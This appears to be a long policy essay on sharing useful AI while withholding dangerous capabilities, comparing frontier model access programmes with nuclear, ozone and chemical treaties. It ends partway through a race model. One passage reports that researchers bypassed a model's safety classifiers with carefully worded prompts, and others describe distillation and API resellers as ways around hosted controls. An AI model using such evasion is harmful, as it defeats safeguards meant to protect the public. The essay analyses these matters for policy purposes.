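If a supplier shares last year's model but withholds this year's, people whose problems the older model can already solve lose little, and there may be many such people. In November 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence published a brief on how countries build AI capacity. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) lists the routes the panel described: using existing systems, running or adapting open models, or building new ones. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from the UN's innovation network, adds that single-task applications in health or farming have already brought documented benefits.

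The panel also described what keeps countries from benefiting once they have access. Models perform much worse in many underrepresented languages. Many countries also need more expertise, relevant data and institutions that can test a system. According to Xinhua, data and the rules for managing it have the highest reuse value but attract the least investment.

Suppose Kenya's health ministry wants an assistant that answers new mothers' questions in Luo. The ministry needs sample questions in Luo, nurses to judge the answers, clinics with an internet connection, and an agency that can tell whether the system is safe. A newer model provides none of these, so keeping the newest model from Kenya for a year might do less harm than failing to pay for the data. Still, a stronger model might learn to answer in Luo from fewer examples, or do some of the work of engineers the ministry can't afford.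 The panel called the economy-wide gains from frontier models uncertain, but they could still be large.

Cybersecurity is the clearest exception, because defenders need a model about as good as the attackers'. Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had opened only to selected partners, to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox 150. That was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with an older Anthropic model, according to the May update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). A bank with only the older model could miss most of the flaws that an attacker with the newer one would find.

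### Blocking dangerous subjects

A developer can instead share a strong model and block particular subjects. It can train the model to refuse requests on those subjects, or add classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and answers and stop the dangerous ones. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 in June 2026. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that Fable 5 made the company's strongest model broadly available while blocking security work that could help attackers as well as defenders.

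Researchers soon got past the block with carefully worded prompts, which led to the American order suspending both models. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* adds that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration attack. The classifiers had failed, but the capability they let through was not unique to Fable 5. Anthropic added more classifiers and released the model again on 1 July.

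The UN panel found that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with few digital resources. Speakers of those languages get a worse service, and attackers anywhere can use the same languages to get around the protections.

Even a good filter blocks many legitimate requests. Suppose a hosted model receives a million requests about software security in a day, 1,000 of them from attackers. The filter blocks 99% of the attackers' requests and, by mistake, 2% of the others. That is 990 harmful requests and 19,980 legitimate ones, so about 95% of the blocked requests are legitimate. Ten harmful requests still get through, and an attacker whose request is blocked can reword it and try again.

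Dangerous capability is easier to withhold in biology because few people need it. Banks, schools and clinics have no reason to ask how to make a virus more contagious, so a strict filter would mainly inconvenience a small number of researchers, whom the developer could check individually.

Developers may even be able to remove some biological knowledge from a model whose weights they publish. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered texts on dangerous biology out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did no worse on unrelated subjects and resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of biothreat-related text. But they could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool. A much larger model might also work out some of the missing steps, which an experiment on small models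 can't rule out.

Filtering helps much less where the danger comes from general skills. AI research, which worries Barnett and Scher, draws on the same programming and reasoning skills that make a model useful for office work. A developer could hardly remove those skills without ruining the product.

### Vetted defenders first

Hacking skill falls between these cases because it is dangerous but defenders need it every day. Developers have therefore tried to choose who gets it. The largest trial so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. The company had concluded that its model Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It kept the model from the public and gave it to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before anyone else had a similar model.

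The launch page of Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, all based in the United States, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations got access to the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output. The model's early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine.

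On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) mentions power, water, health care and communications, and estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect over 100 million people. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) names 14 of the countries: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Of these, only India isn't rich, and none is in Africa or Latin America. Fewer than ten Indian organisations received access, weeks after a ministry and the software industry's association held meetings to seek it.

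The choice probably reflected diplomacy as well as the software's importance. Japan's government and some Japanese banks were among the new members, and the country's digital minister welcomed the wider access for "like-minded nations", according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026). The European Union separately negotiated access for its cybersecurity agency. Kenya has fewer than 60 million people, so an attack on a system that serves only Kenyans could not affect close to 100 million people.

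Kenyans still gained something, because Mozilla's repairs to Firefox also reach users in Nairobi. A country can benefit from this work without ever using the model. But no partner has a reason to scan the software that a Kenyan tax office wrote for itself.

By 22 May the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, and its figures for those projects show where the work stalled.

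| Serious flaws in open-source software | Number by 22 May 2026 |
|---|---|
| The model rated them high or critical | 6,202 |
| People had checked them | 1,752 |
| The checkers agreed that they were real | 1,587 |
| The checkers agreed that they were high or critical | 1,094 |
| Maintainers had received a report | 530 |
| Maintainers had repaired them | 75 |

(The 530 include some flaws that maintainers had asked to receive unchecked.)

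Only 14% of the reported flaws were known to be fixed. Anthropic attributes this partly to the early date of the count and to fixes that maintainers never announced, but it also describes a shortage of people to make repairs. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked the company to send reports more slowly. Companies working on their own code did better, fixing over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a model weaker than Mythos that any customer could use. So a country with few security engineers would gain less from Mythos than a country with many, even if Anthropic gave both access on the same day.

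Since October Anthropic has taken applications for three levels of access, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out.

| Level | Permitted work | Who may apply | Main checks | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Studying malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Identity and basic account security | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Also a track record and staff background checks | Up to 75 |
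| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers | Organisations | Also an in-depth review with the US government | Up to 25 |

This is much more open than the original list. A security officer at a Nairobi hospital could apply for the lowest level with a passport and a paid account, and Anthropic aims to answer in two days. A testing firm applying for the higher levels needs accreditations, certificates or references that established firms are more likely to have. At the top level, the US government would help review whether a Kenyan team could use the model to test Kenya's own power grid.

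Vetting also doesn't protect users from losing access through political decisions. The June 2026 order cut off Glasswing members along with everyone else. CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026) reports that access was first partly restored on 26 June.

### Sharing the work and keeping the model

Even with hosted access, a customer who can type anything into a model can try to get harmful output from it. In August Anthropic began to offer a narrower form of access, in which security companies would build Mythos 5 into their products and the customer would receive only a finished result, such as an alert or a suggested repair. An electricity company in Kenya could have its code checked this way without anyone there writing a prompt.

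This comes closest to the safer substitutes Gabriel and Kasirzadeh have in mind. It works when the customer's need is predictable, but nobody can package a general assistant this way, because its value lies in answering questions the supplier didn't foresee.

An AI's results can also reveal more than they seem to. A software patch is among the most harmless things an AI can produce, but it also reveals to attackers a vulnerability that stays open until users install the patch, as Epoch AI's Firefox test showed.

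The arrangement reduces customers' privacy. Anthropic generally stores the data of everyone in its verification programme to look for misuse, and a country may not want a foreign company to hold something as sensitive as a list of security flaws in its water system. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep such data on cloud systems they control. India's government has gone further and asked for "sovereign hosting" of Anthropic's models, according to Free Press Journal. Depending on the details, that could give India more control over the models and make it harder for Anthropic to monitor their use.

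### How controls wear away

All these methods assume that the withheld capability stays scarce. One reason it doesn't is that training gets cheaper. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. The plausible range was five to 14 months. If cost falls at the same rate, a capability that costs $100 million to train today will cost

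$100 million × (1/2)^(t/h)

after t months, where h is the halving time.

| Halving time | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Time until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | $18.9 million | $3.6 million | 2.8 years |
| 8 months | $35.4 million | $12.5 million | 4.4 years |
| 14 months | $55.2 million | $30.5 million | 7.8 years |

Cheaper chips would make the fall steeper. The estimate also ends in 2023, and methods may have improved faster since.

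*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of gains in compute efficiency. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given capability. The performance effect is that every developer, including the richest, gets more from the same budget. If the cost of a given capability halves every eight months, $100 million will buy in two years what $800 million buys now. A university might then be able to afford something like today's frontier model, but the leading companies will have more capable ones.

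The leaders will therefore usually discover a new danger first, which gives governments some warning. Their lead can also protect software, since a defender with a better model can find a flaw before an attacker does. It helps much less against an engineered virus.

Falling training costs can't explain why Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 93 days behind the best closed models. If costs halve every eight months, they fall by about 23% in 93 days, and even if they halve every five months, they fall by only about 35%. So the developers of open models must be spending nearly as much as the leaders did, finding better methods of their own, or learning from the leaders' models.

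Developers can copy a model's capabilities without stealing its weights. In a method called distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In 2023 Taori and colleagues at Stanford trained a model called Alpaca this way, on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had written for less than $500. The copy learns only what the examples contain, so it is likely to miss skills that nobody thought to ask about. Providers can watch for customers who send questions in bulk, but a copier can spread the questions over many accounts, and the activity on each account may look harmless.

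Resellers also weaken account checks. A reseller opens an account in a permitted country, perhaps under a false identity, and passes on requests from paying customers elsewhere. The provider sees one busy customer, and if it closes the account, the reseller can open another. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported on 24 November that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen AI-driven attacks increase since September. The agency attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to ready-made hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Attackers were thus getting around hosted controls both by using open models and by buying access to closed ones.

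Chips are also smuggled. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he had come to believe smugglers were moving computers with the company's chips. He gave no proof of the scale, but the $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade figures allows a rough guess. If the whole gap were smuggled servers, at an assumed $40,000 for each chip and its share of the server, it would amount to 80,000 chips, well above the abandoned Diffusion Rule's ceiling for most countries.

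Rival suppliers also respond when access stops. During the suspension in June, Sakana AI in Tokyo and 360 Security in Beijing launched models as alternatives to Mythos and Fable (Constantin, 2026, *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*). These companies aren't the best judges of whether their own models are as good, but the German Marshall Fund also cites reports that Chinese models could do most of what Fable 5 did.

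### What a delay buys

Since most controls leak, they may mainly delay the spread of dangerous capability. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months. The German Marshall Fund thought Chinese models were unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. By December, however, AISI judged that the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro performed comparably to Mythos 5, so the head start that Glasswing's first partners got in April lasted about eight months at most.

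Defenders used some of that time well. Between the launch and 22 May, maintainers of open-source software fixed 75 of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported, or roughly 50 a month. Anthropic expected a full human review to confirm nearly 3,900 serious flaws from its scans, and fixing those within a year would take about 325 repairs a month. The pace has since risen sharply in at least one project. The Linux kernel project patched more than 1,000 vulnerabilities of all kinds in October alone, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

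It is harder to tell whether the delay hindered attackers. In early November experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the large number of newly found flaws. Three weeks later the NCSC reported the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, but added that none of the weaknesses involved was new. Attackers were exploiting flaws that organisations could already have fixed, but doing so faster and more cheaply. This is consistent with early access having given defenders a lead on new flaws, but also with attackers not needing new flaws while so many old ones remain unfixed.

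Open models lag behind closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, and Anthropic found that maintainers took only two weeks on average to repair a serious flaw. That lag leaves enough time to protect a browser that updates itself, but a longer head start for Microsoft or Apple would not protect a hospital scanner that staff rarely update. In biology, where defences take much longer to build, a few months is far too short.

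The race also starts again with each new model. On 1 December NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress at the frontier changes the risk for all organisations. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models had just solved AISI's hardest hacking test, a simulated network with no deliberately planted flaws. If downloadable models keep trailing the frontier by the same interval as they have recently, one with that skill may become available to anyone between April and July 2027.

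### Which capabilities can be kept apart, and for how long

AI for most of the uses the UN panel had in mind, such as crop diagnosis, health advice, teaching and translation, can now be shared while dangerous capability is withheld, and this should remain true. These uses don't depend on the newest model or on knowledge of pathogens and exploits. A supplier can share models for them generously, even as open weights, if it has removed the dangerous subjects as well as it can. Someone who puts controls first has little reason to object to a farmer using a model on a phone to diagnose cassava disease.

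Dangerous biological capability can in principle be withheld while useful AI is shared, because very few people need it and because filtering the training data seems to work, at least in small models. How long it could be withheld depends on the least careful developer with a capable model. It might be withheld for years if all the leading developers filtered their data or kept their weights private, but that would end as soon as one of them published an unfiltered model with an expert virologist's skills. Given how far open models generally lag behind closed ones, this could happen within months of the first closed model with those skills.

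AI suppliers can limit who gets hacking capability for a while, but they can't separate the harmful skill from the useful one. Recent figures suggest that users with early access get a head start of four to eight months, which is useful for software that updates quickly. Skill at AI research looks the hardest to separate, since an AI that programs very well can also do much of an AI researcher's work. Chip suppliers can't separate good uses from bad ones at the point of sale, so they have to rely on monitoring what buyers do afterwards.

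Better measurement could settle much of the disagreement about hacking. AISI already tracks how long open models take to match closed ones. Someone would also need to measure how long patches for serious flaws take to be installed in each country, since Anthropic counts the patches that maintainers write, not those that users install. Where installation takes less time than open models take to catch up, giving defenders early access makes people safer. Where it takes longer, as it probably does in many Kenyan hospitals, money for technicians and newer equipment would do more good than a place in Glasswing.

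In biology, the useful measurement would be a trial repeated after each major open release. Researchers could remove the model's safeguards and have novices attempt harmless laboratory procedures that resemble the dangerous ones, some with the model's help and others with only the internet. If the two groups did equally well, the case for restricting that model's weights would be weak. If the group using the model did much better, governments would have evidence for limiting publication before the next release, but the tested model's weights would already be public.

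## Whether shared benefits have bought restraint before

Even if suppliers could separate useful AI from dangerous AI, governments would still have to accept limits in exchange for the useful AI. Supporters of such a trade usually cite nuclear energy as proof that governments will. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do, although *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) cites a figure of about 40 that could build them. It is much harder to tell how many of the others held back because they got help with civilian nuclear technology.

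### The nuclear bargain

In his Atoms for Peace speech, Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers put uranium into a common bank, from which a new agency would supply power stations, hospitals and farms around the world. Governments never built up the bank he had in mind, but in 1957 they founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its experts help countries use nuclear technology, for example to treat cancer, and its inspectors check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. At first the inspectors inspected only the equipment and material that a supplier or owner had placed under their supervision.

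The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 extended the inspections and combined them with promises from both sides. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire any and, under Article III, to let the IAEA check all their nuclear material. Article IV gives every member a right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of it. Under Article VI, all members, including the five with recognised arsenals, must negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

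Scholars disagree about whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was ever a real exchange of peaceful nuclear help for restraint. Stafford and Trager point out that the first American and Soviet drafts dealt only with stopping the spread of weapons. Countries that would have to forgo the weapons objected, and from late 1967 the superpowers revised the text to protect and promote peaceful nuclear cooperation. Dane Swango, a critic whom Stafford and Trager cite, argues that the United States had not committed itself to helping states that joined and was willing to help some that stayed out. Both accounts can be true, because the promise of help may have won signatures before suppliers made their help conditional on signing.

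After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, most major suppliers began requiring recipients to join non-proliferation agreements. Rebecca Davis Gibbons found that the prospect of civilian nuclear technology persuaded some states to join the NPT. In 1978 the United States began requiring countries that received its nuclear exports to accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, adopted the same requirement in 1992, though it later made an exception for India. It therefore took more than two decades to develop a bargain in which states that refused limits lost access.

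The disarmament promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty has no deadline, and all five recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons. Nearly all the other members have stayed in the treaty anyway. Their reasons included alliances with a nuclear power, the expense of a weapons programme and the fear of provoking a neighbour. The treaty's survival therefore can't show that civilian nuclear aid caused their restraint.

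Ukraine came closer to a direct trade. In 1994 it agreed to send the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia in exchange for fuel for its nuclear power stations and security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Ukraine got the fuel, but Russia broke its assurance in 2014 when it seized Crimea. A government considering a similar trade for AI would have good reason to prefer benefits it can collect early.

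### What the studies of nuclear aid found

Civilian nuclear aid can also help a country build a bomb. It trains engineers, and every power reactor produces plutonium. In a crisis, a government with reactors and engineers may start a weapons programme that it would not have started without them.

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received peaceful nuclear aid were more likely to start nuclear weapons programmes and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. The pattern held even when the aid consisted of training scientists or supplying research reactors. After also examining India and Pakistan, Fuhrmann concluded that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

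Matthew Kroenig studied a narrower kind of help, which he called sensitive assistance. It covers bomb designs and the technology for enrichment and reprocessing. Enrichment turns natural uranium into reactor fuel or, if continued far enough, into bomb material. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel. Kroenig argued that such transfers raise the risk of proliferation, according to the summary by Gartzke and Kroenig (2014). Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that countries receiving technical aid from the IAEA for the fuel cycle, the steps from uranium ore to used fuel, were more likely to pursue weapons. If the aid caused this, the agency's work promoting nuclear technology was undermining its work preventing the spread of weapons.

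Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues replied to Fuhrmann in *Correspondence* (2010), published in the same journal as his article. Miller's later study, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), instead examined whether countries that built nuclear power stations went on to seek nuclear weapons, covering about 6,200 country-years (one country in one year) from 1954 to 2000.

| Situation in a given year | Chance of starting a weapons programme | Country-years |
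|---|---|---|
| No power reactor running or under construction | 0.20% | 5,418 |
| Power reactor running or under construction | 0.51% | 780 |
| No power reactor running | 0.25% | 5,606 |
| Power reactor running | 0.17% | 592 |

The risk more than doubles between the first two rows, which seems to support Fuhrmann, but 0.51% of 780 is only four weapons programmes, and one of them, Iran's, began while construction of its reactor had stopped. Countries that build reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial. Once Miller allowed for wealth and industry, the odds of starting a weapons programme were 40% higher in countries with an energy programme, a difference that could easily be chance. In the same calculation, industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven.

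Twenty-eight countries had nuclear energy programmes between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued a weapon. Of the 17 countries that did pursue one after 1954, only Argentina already had a power reactor running, and scholars dispute whether Argentina ever wanted the bomb.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ partly because they measure different kinds of help. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. They include Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, all of which pursued nuclear weapons at some point. In Fuhrmann's study, these countries could count as aid recipients that sought the bomb, depending on the dates, but in Miller's they count as countries that sought it without an energy programme.

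Miller also left out research reactors. In the best-known case of diversion, India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Miller's result therefore gives some reassurance about power stations but little about nuclear help in general.

Cause and effect may also run the other way, because a government that secretly wants a bomb has a reason to ask for reactors and training. France, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan all began building power reactors after they had started weapons programmes. Miller tried to avoid this problem by comparing a country's reactors in one year with its decisions in the next, but a government can plan both long in advance.

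The results also depend on whether a study counts starting a weapons programme or getting a bomb. Four of the nine countries that pursued weapons while they had an energy programme succeeded (44%), compared with three of the eight that pursued them without one (38%). Moving North Korea from the second group to the first changes these rates to 50% and 29%. With only 17 cases, no statistical method can give much certainty.

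None of these studies directly tests the bargain proposed for AI, because much of the aid was not a reward for restraint. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, found that suppliers gave civilian nuclear help mainly for strategic reasons, with very little evidence that they did so to support non-proliferation. A reactor that America gives an ally looks the same in a list of agreements as one offered in exchange for inspections, but only the second gives the recipient a reason to hold back. Fuhrmann did find that NPT members were less likely to start weapons programmes, as Stafford and Trager note, although countries that never wanted the bomb were also the most willing to sign.

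The safest conclusion is that the type of help matters. For AI, the nearest equivalents of enrichment technology are model weights, secret training methods and large numbers of chips, because a recipient can use them to make something dangerous without further help. Hosted access is more like reactor fuel that a supplier delivers year after year.

### How dependence restrained some countries

Miller's explanation for the weak link between nuclear power and nuclear weapons is political. Building power stations makes a country better at nuclear engineering, but it also attracts spies and inspectors and gives the country something to lose if it pursues weapons.

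American intelligence agencies underestimated the progress of nuclear weapons programmes in 15% of their assessments of countries with nuclear energy programmes, compared with 52% for countries without them. These figures come from 60 declassified assessments, which may not be typical. Countries that pursued weapons alongside nuclear energy also faced American sanctions in 29% of the years concerned, compared with 9% for the rest.

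Sweden shows how the dependence could develop. Its government started a nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a bomb. By the early 1960s its reactors used heavy water from the United States, and using them for military purposes would have gone against the spirit of the two countries' agreement. Swedish officials then worked out that reactors using ordinary water and enriched uranium would be cheaper. These produced plutonium less suited to weapons, and they needed American fuel, which came with American inspections. The United States kept the price of the fuel low to encourage this choice. Sweden had other reasons to give up pursuing a bomb, but Miller considers this dependence a significant one.

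Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands about the island's nuclear programme. Most favoured accepting them, because they expected nuclear power to supply half of Taiwan's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced similar pressure from the United States and Canada. Both governments ended their weapons programmes in the late 1970s. They also depended on the United States for military protection, so Miller treats them as easy cases for his theory.

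Cheap hosted AI might work on some governments in the same way. If Kenya's ministries can rent an excellent model for less than it would cost to train a poor one, officials who want a national frontier programme will struggle to get funding. But a supplier of AI would have less power over its customers than the United States had over Taiwan. When Miller wrote, twelve countries made fuel for the most common type of reactor, and eleven belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. American and Chinese AI companies follow no common rules on whom to supply, and a customer that loses access to a hosted model can switch to an open one.

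Dependence also does nothing to restrain a state that refuses the benefits. Israel secretly built a reactor and a reprocessing plant with French help. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely unnoticed, partly because American analysts expected it to start with a power reactor. An AI project that trains secretly on smuggled chips would be taking the same route.

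Other states used the benefits as cover. Iran relied on Article IV to justify enriching uranium, and enriched it almost to weapons grade while denying that it wanted a bomb. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, concedes that the non-proliferation regime has failed to stop several countries from getting nuclear weapons but calls it "one of the last points of stability that we have", according to The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction*.

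Some later agreements closed this gap by sharing reactors but not the means to make fuel. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* describes American deals with the United Arab Emirates, completed in 2009, and later with Taiwan, in which both gave up fuel-making. An AI agreement could likewise guarantee the use of models but not the means to train them. Stating this limit at the start would be wise, since states that have read "peaceful technology" broadly for decades are unlikely to accept a narrower reading later.

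### The ozone treaty

The clearest success for a bargain of this sort is an environmental treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Governments agreed to cut and later end the production of CFCs, chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and production of the main ozone-destroying chemicals has fallen by about 99%.

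India and China stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first. They had done little to cause ozone depletion, and hundreds of millions of their people did not yet own a refrigerator. In 1990 the members created a fund, which industrialised countries paid for, to cover the extra cost of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals. Developing countries already had ten more years than rich ones to meet their targets. The amended treaty also acknowledged that their ability to comply would depend on the promised money and technology. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

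Developing and industrialised countries have the same number of seats on the committee that runs the fund. Applicants can also calculate how much money they need. For example, a refrigerator factory in Nairobi could work out what new compressors would cost and ask for that amount.

Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty. A country with no CFC factory would therefore have lost its supply by staying out, whereas joining gave it time and money to stop using CFCs.

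This would have worked less well without substitutes. People wanted refrigeration and didn't care whether it used CFCs, and the large chemical companies expected to sell the replacements. Cheating could also be detected from a distance. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising, and air samples later helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down and emissions fell again.

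Frontier AI has substitutes for some purposes, such as the cassava model that runs on a phone, and a fund could pay for the phones, local data and training. But a government that wants the strongest hacking tools or the fastest research has no harmless substitute to buy. Also, nobody can calculate the extra cost of giving up a frontier model, because nobody knows what it would have been worth.

As with CFCs, a few producers control the supply of advanced chips, so members could refuse to sell them to outsiders, as long as China can't supply them instead. Violations would be harder to detect than with CFCs. Satellites can find a large data centre from its buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, but measuring the air above it can't show whether the chips are training a dangerous model or serving an online shop.

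### The chemical weapons treaty

Chemical weapons are closer to AI in one respect, because the same substance often has both dangerous and harmless uses. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, and armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore bans chemicals according to their purpose. It also sorts chemicals that pose particular risks into lists, with stricter rules for those with few peaceful uses.

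Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention get a promise of trade in return for giving up chemical weapons and admitting inspectors. Under Article XI, they should not keep restrictions among themselves that would hamper peaceful chemistry and are incompatible with the treaty. The treaty also limits sales of listed chemicals to countries outside it, so chemical companies had a commercial reason to want their governments to join. Almost every country has joined. In 2023 inspectors confirmed that the United States had destroyed the last declared stockpile, bringing the total destroyed worldwide to more than 72,000 tonnes.

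About 40 countries, most of them rich, also coordinate their export controls through the Australia Group, which began in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. Some countries outside the group, including Iran, have complained that its controls break the promise in Article XI. Its members answer that the treaty also forbids them to help anyone make chemical weapons, so they have to check what their companies sell. Both claims have some basis in the text. A promise of open trade in AI would probably lead to the same dispute, since suppliers would want to keep the power to block risky sales.

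Trade was probably not the main reason major powers gave up chemical weapons. Protective suits reduce the weapons' effect on a modern army, and the largest powers had nuclear and conventional weapons to rely on. Because they had these substitutes, the Chemical Weapons Convention fits the pattern Emery-Xu and colleagues found in arms control. Syria, whose government was fighting for survival and had fewer alternatives, joined in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes. International investigators later concluded that its forces had used sarin again in 2017.

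*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites the convention as one template for limits on the computing power used in a training run. The comparison works fairly well for large clusters of chips, which stay in one place where inspectors can visit them, but badly for trained models. An army needs tonnes of a nerve agent, and factories, storage tanks and lorries to handle it, while someone who has copied a model's weights can carry them on a disk.

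### When sharing stops a race

The historical cases mix so many causes that some researchers have turned to mathematical models. Stafford and Trager imagine two states trying to develop "transformative AI", a breakthrough that changes their strategic position. One state starts some number of discoveries ahead of the other.

In each period, each state decides whether to pay for research. Research may produce a discovery, and it may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery could be the breakthrough, but neither state knows in advance which one will be. At the end of the period, the leader decides whether to give the laggard some of its older discoveries.

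Each discovery is worth a total of α per period. The leader gets all of α while it alone has the discovery, and each state gets α/2 once they share it. After the breakthrough, the winner receives a gain and the loser suffers a loss in every later period.

The states can avoid a race if the laggard stops its research and the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one, which keeps the gap between them the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing. The leader gives up α/2 per period for each discovery it shares, but it is sure to reach the breakthrough first. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research, and both have fewer accidents.

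The size of the gap often determines whether the deal holds. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, losing the race reduces a state's payoff by 4 per period.

| Leader's head start | Does the leader share? | Does the laggard stop? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Yes | No | Race |
| 2 discoveries | Yes | Yes | Deal |
| 3 or more discoveries | No | Yes | Race |

In Stafford and Trager's model, a laggard only one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to stop racing, and a leader three discoveries ahead is too secure to share in return for a deal. An agreement therefore needs a gap between the two, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. If the harm from losing falls from 4 to 1, no gap produces an agreement, because the leader is no longer worried enough to share. Higher stakes can therefore make an agreement easier to reach.

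If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far behind gives up without being offered anything. If the laggard's accidents would do enough harm, the leader may still share to keep it from doing its own research. This is one selfish reason to help a country like Kenya, but only if Kenya would otherwise run dangerous experiments.

The nuclear case fits the model loosely. American intelligence judged in 1958 that several countries could build a bomb within a decade, so the superpowers had a reason to offer them something in return for restraint. Most other countries were far enough behind to find help with nuclear energy attractive.

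Stafford and Trager also find situations in which sharing technology with the laggard works and paying it doesn't. A laggard that takes money and stops its research falls further behind every year. Eventually it can no longer threaten to resume the race, and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to the leader that it can still make that threat. Hosted access probably has the same weakness as money, since a customer learns to use the model without learning how to build one.

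A deal can survive without perfect inspection. Some survive even if the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research, because research is expensive and an accident could expose it. Others survive even if the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, as long as the leader hands something over on a fixed schedule.

Under the deal, the laggard lets its rival win, and the leader does not have to share the final breakthrough. It is hard to imagine China accepting permanent second place in return for a supply of older American technology. The model also has only two players, so it leaves out criminals who might steal what the leader shares.

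### A model in which sharing technology backfires

An earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman leads to a different conclusion. Each team in the model chooses only how much safety to give up for speed. A team's safety level, s, is the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, and at 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

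Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by going below s − Δ. Winning that way would be worth almost s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The follower therefore leaves the leader alone as long as

s ≤ Δ / e

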